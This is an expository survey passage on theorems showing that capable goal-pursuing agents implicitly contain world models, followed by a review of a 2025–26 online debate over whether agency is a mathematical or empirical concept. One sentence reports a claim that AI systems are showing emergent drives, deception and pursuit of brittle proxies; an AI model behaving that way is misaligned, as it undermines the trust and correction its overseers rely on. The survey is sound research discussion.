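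The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose that storms come on 20% of days and that an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether there will be one. If someone causes a storm on a randomly chosen fraction q of days, the chance of a storm becomes 0.2 + 0.8q, which passes one half at q = 0.375. An agent that adapts perfectly switches its guess from no storm to storm at exactly that value. Anyone who knows the scoring rule can work backwards from 0.375 to find that storms come on 20% of ordinary days.

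The same method reveals causes. If someone also pushes the needle down every day, storms become no more likely, so an agent that adapts well still changes its guess at 0.375. An agent that treated a pushed needle like one that fell by itself would predict a storm much sooner and lose points. Repeating the test for other variables shows which of them influence which.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that someone with the causal model can work out the best decision under any of these shifts. In 2025 Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to agents whose decisions affect their environment.

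### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent might instead stay in one environment and face many different goals. Researchers had long disagreed about whether such an agent needs a model of its environment. Unlike Craik, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) gave a formal answer in *General agents contain world models*.

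Their environment is an MDP without a reward function, with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state, and every state must be reachable from every other. The cat's house fails this last condition because the cat can never leave the cellar, so we add a flap that always lets it back into the hall.

Goals are built from simple conditions, such as being in a certain state or taking a certain action there. The agent may have to meet a condition now, at the next step or eventually. Conditions can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of conditions in it. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair often fails, looking for the engineer gives the robot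 a better chance of success.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. Its failure rate δ bounds its regret, meaning that for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 80% of the time. This condition concerns only competence, and the agent's preferences need not satisfy any axioms.

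### Reading the odds from a first move

The proof gives a procedure for finding any transition probability from the agent's choices. Suppose that we want to know how often the stiff cellar door opens when the cat pushes it. The cat starts in the garden with a goal that offers two branches:

- go left first, and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes;
- go right first, and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes.

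The cat cannot influence the door. It can always return to the hall for another push, and there is no time limit, so the only decision that matters is which branch to commit to on its first move. If the door opens half the time, the best chances of success are as follows.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 83% | Right |
| 4 | 38% | 62% | Right |
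| 5 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 6 | 83% | 17% | Left |

An observer raises k from zero and notes when the cat first goes left. Here that happens at k = 5, so the estimate is 5/10, or 0.5. The switch always comes at the median number of openings, which is close to the average.

A competent but imperfect cat can't move the switch far. The two branches are closest at k = 4 and k = 5, where the worse branch offers only about 60% of the better one's chance of success. A cat with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve at least 90% of the better branch's chance, so it has to choose correctly at every k. A cat with a failure rate of 0.5 could choose wrongly only at k = 4 or k = 5, which gives an estimate of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6.

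Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. The procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the conditions, and it requires observing only the agent's choices, not its internal workings.

### The error bound

Theorem 1 limits how wrong the estimate can be. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, then for any goal depth n greater than 1,

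|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push adds two conditions to the sequence, one for reaching the hall and pushing and one for the result, and the first move adds one more, so a test with 100 pushes has a depth of 201. For a door that opens half the time and a cat with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is √(0.5 / (200 × 0.9)), or about 0.053. The door's probability of opening can therefore be estimated from the cat's choices to within about five percentage points.

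The failure rate matters little. A cat that does only a tenth as well as possible (δ = 0.9) reveals the odds equally well if it maintains that standard over 900 pushes. Over that many pushes, unless k is close to the true median, one branch is almost certain to succeed and the other almost certain to fail, so even a very poor agent must choose the right branch.

The probabilities of rare events are much harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the same 100 pushes and failure rate of 0.1 give an error bound of about 0.003, three times the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent may have no information about some unlikely transitions. This limits one of the uses they propose, extracting a capable agent's model to check its plans for safety, because many dangerous outcomes are unlikely.

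The theorem also requires less causal knowledge than the one about shifts. Suppose each state records both the weather and the position of the needle. An agent pursuing goals needs to know only how likely each combination is after each action. Almost any such probabilities fit both the hypothesis that storms move the needle and the hypothesis that the needle causes storms. An agent needs to know which is true only if it has to cope with someone pushing the needle.

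### Short-sighted agents and agents with one goal

The bound is uninformative at a depth of 1, and Theorem 2 shows that no proof could give a better one for short-sighted agents, meaning agents that are optimal for every goal they must achieve at the next step. Such an agent's choices set no limit on any transition probability. If all actions have the same effects in every state, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so no observed choice can rule out any value between 0 and 1. At most, the agent's choices show that one action is at least as likely as another to bring about some result.

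The policy of an agent with only one goal may contain little information about its environment, even if the agent looks far ahead. In 2026 Harwood, Faustino and Altair studied agents that maximize a single reward, assuming that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. They found that an optimal policy for an environment with N states and m actions carries exactly N log₂ m bits of information about the environment. If the reward depends only on the state, swapping the names of two actions in one state gives an equally likely environment in which the optimal choice in that state is swapped too. All m^N policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal, so learning which one is optimal conveys N log₂ m bits.

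With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while the transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities. A reward maximizer's choices are evidence about its environment, but they contain far too little information to specify a model of it. Theorem 1 lets us infer much more because it assumes the agent is competent at many goals, and each goal adds another observable choice.

### Recovering a model that was known to exist

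Richens and colleagues tested a simplified form of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and recovered a model from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these settings.

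| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its condition.

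The agents, however, were built to learn a model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, though the procedure used only its choices. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, an agent tries each pair about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting the results would give an average error of about 0.03, almost exactly the error in the last row. The procedure therefore recovered nearly everything the agents had learned about the transitions. This is good evidence that it works in a small world, but it doesn't show whether agents that weren't built to learn a model acquire one, which was the question Brooks had raised.

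### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026) dropped both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Randomness has a price, because an agent can now hedge. If the cat chooses its branch by tossing a coin, it succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best choice. It therefore has a failure rate of at most 0.5 without knowing anything about the door. The theorem for randomizing agents accordingly requires δ to be below ½. With N pushes and L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

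√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For 100 pushes, a failure rate of 0.1 and a door that opens half the time, this gives about 0.08, compared with 0.053 for the agent that never randomizes. As δ approaches ½, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

The result for agents with poor vision is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In a connected environment, a cat that moves at random will eventually make its hundred pushes without noticing any of them, and the door will open as often as it would for a cat that could see. Only the first move still requires knowledge. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to true states, so an agent can achieve one without being aware of it. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere would not need to know anything. Moving at random also stops being optimal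 if delay is penalized, so the theorem might then be false.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The goal about ten pushes covers 1,024 sequences of results, and the number doubles with every further push. Cifuentes instead has the agent choose between two sequences, the door opening r times in a row or sticking s times in a row. If the door opens 20% of the time, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row (21%) to one opening (20%), but prefers one opening to eight failures in a row (17%). These two choices alone show that the door's probability of opening is between 18.8% and 20.3%. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n. The procedure in the experiment had already used such goals, but without as good a guarantee.

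### Good on average

Theorem 1 is useless for an agent that fails completely at even one goal. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) therefore replaces the worst case with an average over a specified set of goals and allows the agent to randomize.

The central step treats each goal as a bet. Suppose that one branch succeeds with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, and that the agent puts probability w on the worse one. Its regret, as a share of the best possible performance, is then

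δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the better branch succeeds 80% of the time and the agent chooses the worse one 20% of the time, its regret is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. If the branches are almost equal, a wrong choice adds almost no regret. Low average regret therefore requires the agent to choose correctly when one branch is clearly better, but not when the two are close.

This leads to a bound on the average error over all transitions. If N is the number of pushes, δ̄ the average regret and γ any margin between 0 and ½ that separates clear questions from close ones, the average error is at most

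t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

With 100 pushes, an average regret of 1% and γ = 0.05, the first two terms are about 0.11 and 0.055. The second term does not shrink with more pushes, whereas Theorem 1 gives any desired accuracy if the goals are deep enough. This weaker result follows from an assumption that real systems are much more likely to meet.

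Even a perfect agent's choices do not reveal everything about cause and effect. Suppose the hall has two stiff doors, each of which opens half the time, and the cat can push only one at a time. Each door might open exactly when the other would, or only when the other would stick. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so no choice could reveal whether the other door would have opened. Nayebi concludes that competence of this kind implies knowledge of what actions do, but not of counterfactuals.

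### What has to be in memory

When an agent cannot see the whole state, Nayebi asks it to bet on future observations instead of hidden states, which avoids goals that the agent could achieve without knowing it. A simple bet on whether an event will happen shows only which outcome the agent thinks more likely, since probabilities of 60% and 80% call for the same bet. To recover the probability itself, one can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. This is Savage's method, except that here the bets have to pay off in the real environment. With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 1%.

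These bets lead to a theorem about memory. Suppose that two histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way, so it wins half its bets on average when it could have won 80%, a regret of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. An agent with lower regret over such pairs must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

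Nayebi draws further conclusions from this that go beyond what the mathematics supports. If the tasks fall into separate blocks, the memory must keep the distinctions that matter in each block, which the paper calls informational modularity. But the theorem does not require the memory to store them in separate places. If the right bet depends on lasting conditions, the memory must track those conditions. The paper compares this with the role of emotions, but a stored label such as "winter" would also satisfy the theorem.

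In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must act in several environments without being told which one it is in. They prove that if two environments call for different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different distribution of memories in each when it reaches that state. In a second theorem, they prove that if the memory is good enough to estimate the values of certain extra goals, it also determines the approximate effects of each action. These goals measure the average result of a single step, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

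The experiment used a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach the upper or the lower end, and in half the episodes the controls for up and down are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, an agent that could see its last few moves 88%, and two recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, 75% and 78%. The researchers then tried to read from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. This was impossible on the first visit to the fork, because nothing in the corridor gives a clue. On later visits they succeeded at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory, and no more often than by chance for the one without.

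The experiment illustrates the idea better than it tests the theorem. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each environment separately, and that policy never needs to try a direction to see what happens. An agent that isn't told about the controls has to guess at its first visit to the fork, because its memory cannot yet differ between the two environments. By the theorem's logic, no such agent comes close enough to the best policies for the theorem to apply. A version of the theorem that compared agents with the best policy for an agent that doesn't know the environment would suit the experiment better.

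### Recoverable, stored, used

The main objection to these results concerns the word "contain", since information can be recovered from something that does not represent it. An astronomer can work out the length of the lunar month from a printed tide table, because the highest tides follow the phases of the moon, but the table does not represent the moon or use it to predict anything. Similarly, if someone wrote down the right first move for every goal about the cellar door, the procedure would recover the door's odds from that list, although the list has no entry for them.

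Richens and colleagues accept part of this. They write that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but does not show how the agent uses the model, for example whether it plans with it. Their claim that there is no "model-free path to general agents" is therefore true only in a limited sense. A capable agent trained without being given a model must still contain the information in one, because its policy determines the transition probabilities. But the agent need not use anything like a model when it acts.

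The number of goals grows exponentially with depth, even if each goal offers only two sequences, so a list of choices covering deep goals would soon be too large for any computer to hold. An agent of reasonable size that does well at all of them must compute its choices, and a model of the environment is an obvious way to do that. This is a good reason to expect real models in capable agents, but it isn't part of any of the proofs. Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem came closer to proving that agents contain such models, since it is about a record that the regulator keeps. The theorems about memory also establish that something is stored, since the agent acts only on what it remembers.

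To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to change its internal state. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the network's predictions changed to suit the new position. Disconnecting the integrator in a heating controller provides the same kind of evidence. Richens and colleagues argue that if the criterion for having a model is that behaviour adapts correctly to such changes, then by the 2024 theorem the test comes close to assuming the causal model it is supposed to find.

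Another objection is that the goals are in effect questions about probability. To choose between "at most 43 openings" and "more than 43" in a hundred pushes, an agent has to know roughly how often the door opens, so naturally its choices reveal this. Cifuentes makes a similar point about the agent that cannot see, which only has to work out which count is more likely. The theorem is still informative, because it shows how few and how simple the questions can be and exactly how accurate the answers must be. But people hardly ever give instructions of this form. An agent that is excellent at cleaning kitchens and booking flights might fail at them, and the theorem would then not apply to it. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be enough, and the result would be much stronger if one of these consisted of tasks that people do give agents.

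### Large trained models

The conditions fit the grids and random environments in the experiments much better than the places where people use AI agents. An office or the internet has no agreed list of states, and much of either is hidden from the agent and changes over time. Even in the small 20-state environment, no agent met the worst-case condition. The average-case theorem removes that difficulty, but only for the goals included in the average.

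Richens and colleagues ran their procedure on small agents that planned with an explicit model, and Yamin and colleagues trained small networks on their fork. Nayebi suggests that researchers could test the most capable AI agents on the bets with varying lotteries in realistic settings, which would be the natural next step.

Researchers could have a language model play a text-based game whose hidden odds they had set. After it had played for a while, they could offer it the two-sequence goals, record its first moves and compare the recovered odds with the true ones. They would have to keep the rules out of the prompt, since otherwise the procedure might only recover what the model had just read. They could also test whether the recovered odds predict the model's behavior in other tasks. If they do, that would be some evidence that the model uses them.

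Success in a game would not yet let anyone extract a model's knowledge of a subject that people do not understand, which is one of the things Richens and colleagues hope for. The observer must name the states before asking about the transitions between them, and must be able to tell whether the agent has reached a goal. If the agent knows more than its supervisors, they may have no words for the distinctions that matter most.

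## Is agency a mathematical or an empirical concept? The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Suppose researchers recovered odds from a language model's choices, as the world-model theorems suggest they can, and the odds bore no relation to the true ones. The theorems would still be true, since the model might not meet their conditions. It is harder to say whether the result would count against the concept of an agent. Carnap held that a logical concept should yield theorems and any other concept should yield empirical laws, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers disagreed about which of the two a theory of agents should yield.

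In geometry, the word "triangle" can name either a mathematical or an empirical concept. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and no measurement could refute this. The claim that light rays form such triangles is empirical, and astronomers have found it slightly wrong near the sun. A theory of agents likewise consists of theorems about whatever meets its definitions and a separate claim that people, firms or language models meet them. Most of the dispute is about that claim.

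### Altair's case for doing without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Altair (2025) defended the mathematical study of agents against people who keep asking what experiments it involves. AI safety researchers call this field "agent foundations", and it includes the work of Garrabrant, Demski and Wentworth. Altair holds that agents are a real phenomenon but that the methods for studying them are almost entirely mathematical, so the field is neither ordinary science nor ordinary mathematics.

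On this view, agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, much as a sum doesn't depend on whether someone does it with beads or transistors. A chemist needs many measurements, because everyday experience fits countless theories of matter. Altair thinks that decades of living among people and long conversations with other researchers already supply enough data about agents, but that those data are not yet understood. In AI, people also already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to find out what follows from them, for instance what fraction of systems will seek power.

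Altair wrote that researchers could not experiment on powerful agents, because none existed and building one would be far too dangerous. Experiments on the AI models of 2025 would not help either, because those models did not show the phenomenon.

Altair cites the theory of computation as a precedent. Archimedes could not have worked it out, since nothing in his experience pointed towards computing machines, but Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have, without knowing about transistors. Physicists and computer scientists likewise developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

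Altair added that Turing had wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers doubted this, one citing Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing, and Altair admitted to not being very confident about it. The readers were right, since Turing was answering Hilbert's question about logic. This weakens the comparison, because Turing could tell when he had answered Hilbert's question, and "What is agency?" has no such end point.

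Altair's other precedents give his argument little support. Cosmologists cannot experiment on the early universe, but they have measured in great detail the radiation it left behind. As Altair points out, the first nuclear reactor worked at the first attempt, but Enrico Fermi's group had already built and measured a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite.

### People and chatbots as test cases

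The longest reply came from an anonymous commenter, who claimed no expertise in AI safety. The commenter argued that for every mathematical model that predicts a complicated system well, there are vastly more that look just as good and predict nothing, and only observation can tell them apart. Researchers can already observe people and AI models, the commenter added, and anyone can question the models cheaply and as often as they like. The commenter saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about machines that don't exist yet if it has no implications for either people or current models.

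A defender could say the theory applies only above some level of ability. The commenter thought this made the problem worse, and quoted Nate Soares's expectation that the first minds people build will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" without a clearly separate goal. A theory too tidy to describe people would then also be too tidy to describe the first dangerous machines. This seems to me the best argument in the exchange, because it relies on a belief common among the people it is aimed at.

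The commenter also denied that the data were complete. People resemble the agents of the theory in some ways and not in others, and which ways is an empirical question. Answering it for AI models may be the most important use a theory of agency could have.

Computation may be an unusually easy precedent. The commenter quoted the AI researcher Conor Leahy, who contrasted computation, where people found a deep and correct way of thinking, with consciousness, where it isn't clear that one exists. Comparing agency with computation assumes that agency is also an easy case. The record since 2007 gives this worry some support. The rival definitions of computability proved equivalent within a few years, whereas the proposed measures of goal-directedness still give conflicting results for simple triangles and mice.

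### Concepts that people reached by thinking

The commenter aysja objected to the claim that work without experiments nearly always fails. Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines all came from philosophical or mathematical thinking. So did Rolf Landauer's lower limit on the energy needed to erase one bit, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", an ordered structure that doesn't simply repeat. Most such ideas fail, but so do most experiments, and aysja thought the value of the successes should also count.

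The anonymous commenter answered that these ideas succeeded only because scientists later checked them against experiments, corrected some and threw others away. That is true of Schrödinger's prediction, which biologists could confirm only by finding out what genes are made of, but not of Turing's and Shannon's theorems, which no experiment could refute. The list therefore contains successes of both of Carnap's kinds, so it doesn't show which kind agency would be.

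Mateusz Bagiński accepted that the theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation, but thought it might instead resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to simulate or measure the rest. His example was Kleiber's law, which states that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses about 8 times as much energy. Biologists found the pattern by measurement, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived it from the networks that distribute resources through the body. Someone who reasoned about animals without measuring them would probably not have known that there was a ¾ power to explain. Bagiński called the shape of the theory "an open a posteriori question", meaning one that only experience can settle.

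The anonymous commenter quoted an old argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that the search for simple laws worked for the planets but might fail to explain what makes people happy or start-ups succeed. Ngo then wrote under the same post that he had changed his position dramatically, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Where are the predictions?

In reply, Altair narrowed the original claim, explaining that "experiments" had meant things like training networks, not all contact with reality. Altair constantly worried about whether a conjecture's assumptions matched real systems, and would look for ways to apply a theory as soon as it made strong claims. But after more than three years of work there was no such theory, and Altair would not be surprised if it took a few more years. The work was meant to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity,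 and the theory should eventually make testable predictions about "current and near-future systems".

If the finished theory has to predict how real systems behave, Altair is in effect conceding that agency is an empirical concept in Carnap's sense and that the theorems are a step toward laws. That requirement also fits badly with the statement that present models don't show the phenomenon, because then there would be nothing in them to predict. Altair could reconcile the two by saying that the theory will cover weak agents as well as strong ones, and that weak ones are merely a poor place to start.

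Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have criticized for studying energies that no experiment can reach. Showell thought agent foundations had the same problem because it reasons about idealized superintelligent systems. Altair denied that most of the work by Garrabrant, Demski, Wentworth, Ngo or Turner is like that. Showell asked to see its predictions, and argued that the field's persistent failure to connect its models with real systems was a reason to doubt the models' relevance.

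Cole Wyeth drew a prediction about real systems from theory. The universal distribution weights every computable explanation of a sequence by the length of its program, much as AIXI weights environments. Wyeth had predicted that language models would predict it reasonably well from examples in the prompt, without extra training, and reported that they apparently do. But Wyeth called the connection very loose, "reasonably well" is hard to get wrong, and the result is about forecasting sequences rather than pursuing goals. The theorems about world models are a more promising link between theory and real systems, since they concern agents that pursue goals.

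Duncan Sabien, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that events are bearing out the institute's core predictions about how machines would be misaligned, including emergent drives, deception and the pursuit of brittle proxies. He admits that these predictions are probably not rooted in technical detail in the way a critic would want. They owe more to informal arguments like Omohundro's than to any theorem, so if they are right, they support those arguments without showing that the formal concepts are fruitful.

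Some theories of agency make claims about people and current models. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed active inference, which its supporters present as a very general theory of agency in living systems. Jan Kulveit has applied it to language models as an unusual kind of agent, and he describes this work in an interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. A theory this broad meets the anonymous commenter's first demand, but it has to avoid the opposite failing of fitting whatever a system does.

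### Particular puzzles or a new theory

People in agent foundations often say that "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay advanced AI until the mathematics is ready. The essay *We are confused about agency* argues that the claim is probably wrong, though its writer, who works in the field, is only about 65% confident of this. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory all describe agents formally and share powerful tools such as probability. The writer expects agency to resemble biological life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but too many different mechanisms for a single elegant theory to cover.

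On this view, people should name the puzzles that matter, such as how a system could reliably allow others to correct it, or how to design a powerful learning algorithm whose knowledge people can read. Solving these puzzles does not require a definition of agency, just as a doctor does not need a definition of life.

Ngo replied that the phrase means researchers have a theory, expected utility maximization, whose anomalies and limitations suggest that a much better one remains to be found. A physicist before Einstein could have defended the old ideas of space and time by pointing to all the equations that used them successfully, and would have been mistaken. The program that takes $5 when it could have had $10 looks like an anomaly in expected utility maximization.

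The writer answered that Einstein started from a specific puzzle, that every steadily moving observer measures the same speed of light, and that most scientific progress outside physics doesn't replace one elegant theory with another. Another commenter argued that a theory of agents with limited computing power should reduce to the existing theory as the limit is removed. The writer accepted this but pointed out that it shows only what a clean theory would look like if one existed.

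Ngo also wanted people to work on the clearest anomalies, so the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. He would choose the puzzles that count most against the present theory, and the writer would choose those that matter most for safety, but these may be the same puzzles. For example, an agent that lets people correct it is hard to describe as maximizing a fixed utility function, so correction is both a safety problem and a candidate anomaly.

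Tsvi Benson-Tilsen pressed the comparison with biology, pointing out that biologists before Darwin also had a large literature and, after Linnaeus, a scheme for classifying species, but still lacked the concepts they needed. The writer guessed that people understand agency better today than they understood life in 1800, and that one person could assemble existing work into an account about as good as evolution and genetics are for biology. Benson-Tilsen called this a low bar. Both agreed that meeting it would not be enough for alignment, but Benson-Tilsen thought that one cannot study trust or correction separately, because an agent able to rewrite itself may discard whatever part people had studied. In his view, one has to understand minds in general to know which parts will last.

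### Agents as a cluster

Someone in the same discussion asked which of some twenty things are agents. Another participant answered yes for a dog, an ant swarm and the company Amazon, no for evolution by natural selection, and undecided for a thermostat. This participant treats agents as "an empirical cluster" of things that learn, plan and steer towards narrow targets, and holds that the cluster has no sharp definition. Zoologists treated fish the same way before they adopted the concept *piscis*. An objector replied that doing without a rigorous definition means giving up a great deal, at least for safety.

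A third participant said that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings exists only in our descriptions. The reply was that some boundaries can be measured. The molecules of a chair bind to one another much more strongly than to the floor, and far more information flows within a person's brain than between two people exchanging comments online. If that is right, an observer could judge a Cartesian frame good or bad by checking whether its boundary falls where the flow is weak. Nobody in the exchange turned this into a theorem, and the test would be hard to apply to a firm whose staff talk mostly to customers.

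Two statements from 2026 also treat agency as a subject for ordinary science. Carleton University's *Common Agent Theory* (2026) expresses the hope that many researchers will gradually build a shared theory, as in any scientific field, and notes that cognitive science has in effect been working on one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2026) describes agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which AI systems can exercise to some degree. A capacity that comes in degrees is something to measure, as temperature is, and the test of the concept would be whether the measurements obey any laws.

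### What each side would accept

| Position | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Altair | An exact concept of a powerful but safe optimizer, theorems that help people to build one, and eventually tested predictions |
| The anonymous commenter | Correct predictions about people or present AI models, including the respects in which they behave like agents |
| Work on particular puzzles | A solution to a named problem, such as a system that reliably accepts correction |
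| Ngo's search for a new theory | A theory that removes the anomalies of expected utility and changes how people think about agency |
| Benson-Tilsen | An account of which elements of a mind last when it changes itself, and so determine its effects |

The third row fits neither of Carnap's branches very well. It is closer to Kitcher's standard of answering significant questions, and someone could meet it with a working design and hardly any theorems. The essay's series, *Meta-theory of rationality*, distinguishes between theories that help people build agents, describe agents, or become better agents. A theory might succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

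Another commenter set the most demanding standard, wanting to be able to design an agent whose properties are known as exactly as those of a nuclear power plant. Nuclear engineers know in advance how much energy and radiation a plant will produce, and can predict how it might fail. Meeting this standard for agents requires both theorems and measurements.

Bagiński described a more modest result that should satisfy both Altair and the anonymous commenter, in which someone proves something surprising about a class of agents that includes people and then checks whether it is true of people. The two sides disagree more about what would count as failure. For the anonymous commenter, a theory that makes no predictions about existing systems has already failed. Altair gives no date by which the lack of predictions should count against the approach, and says only that a few more years without them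 would be no surprise.
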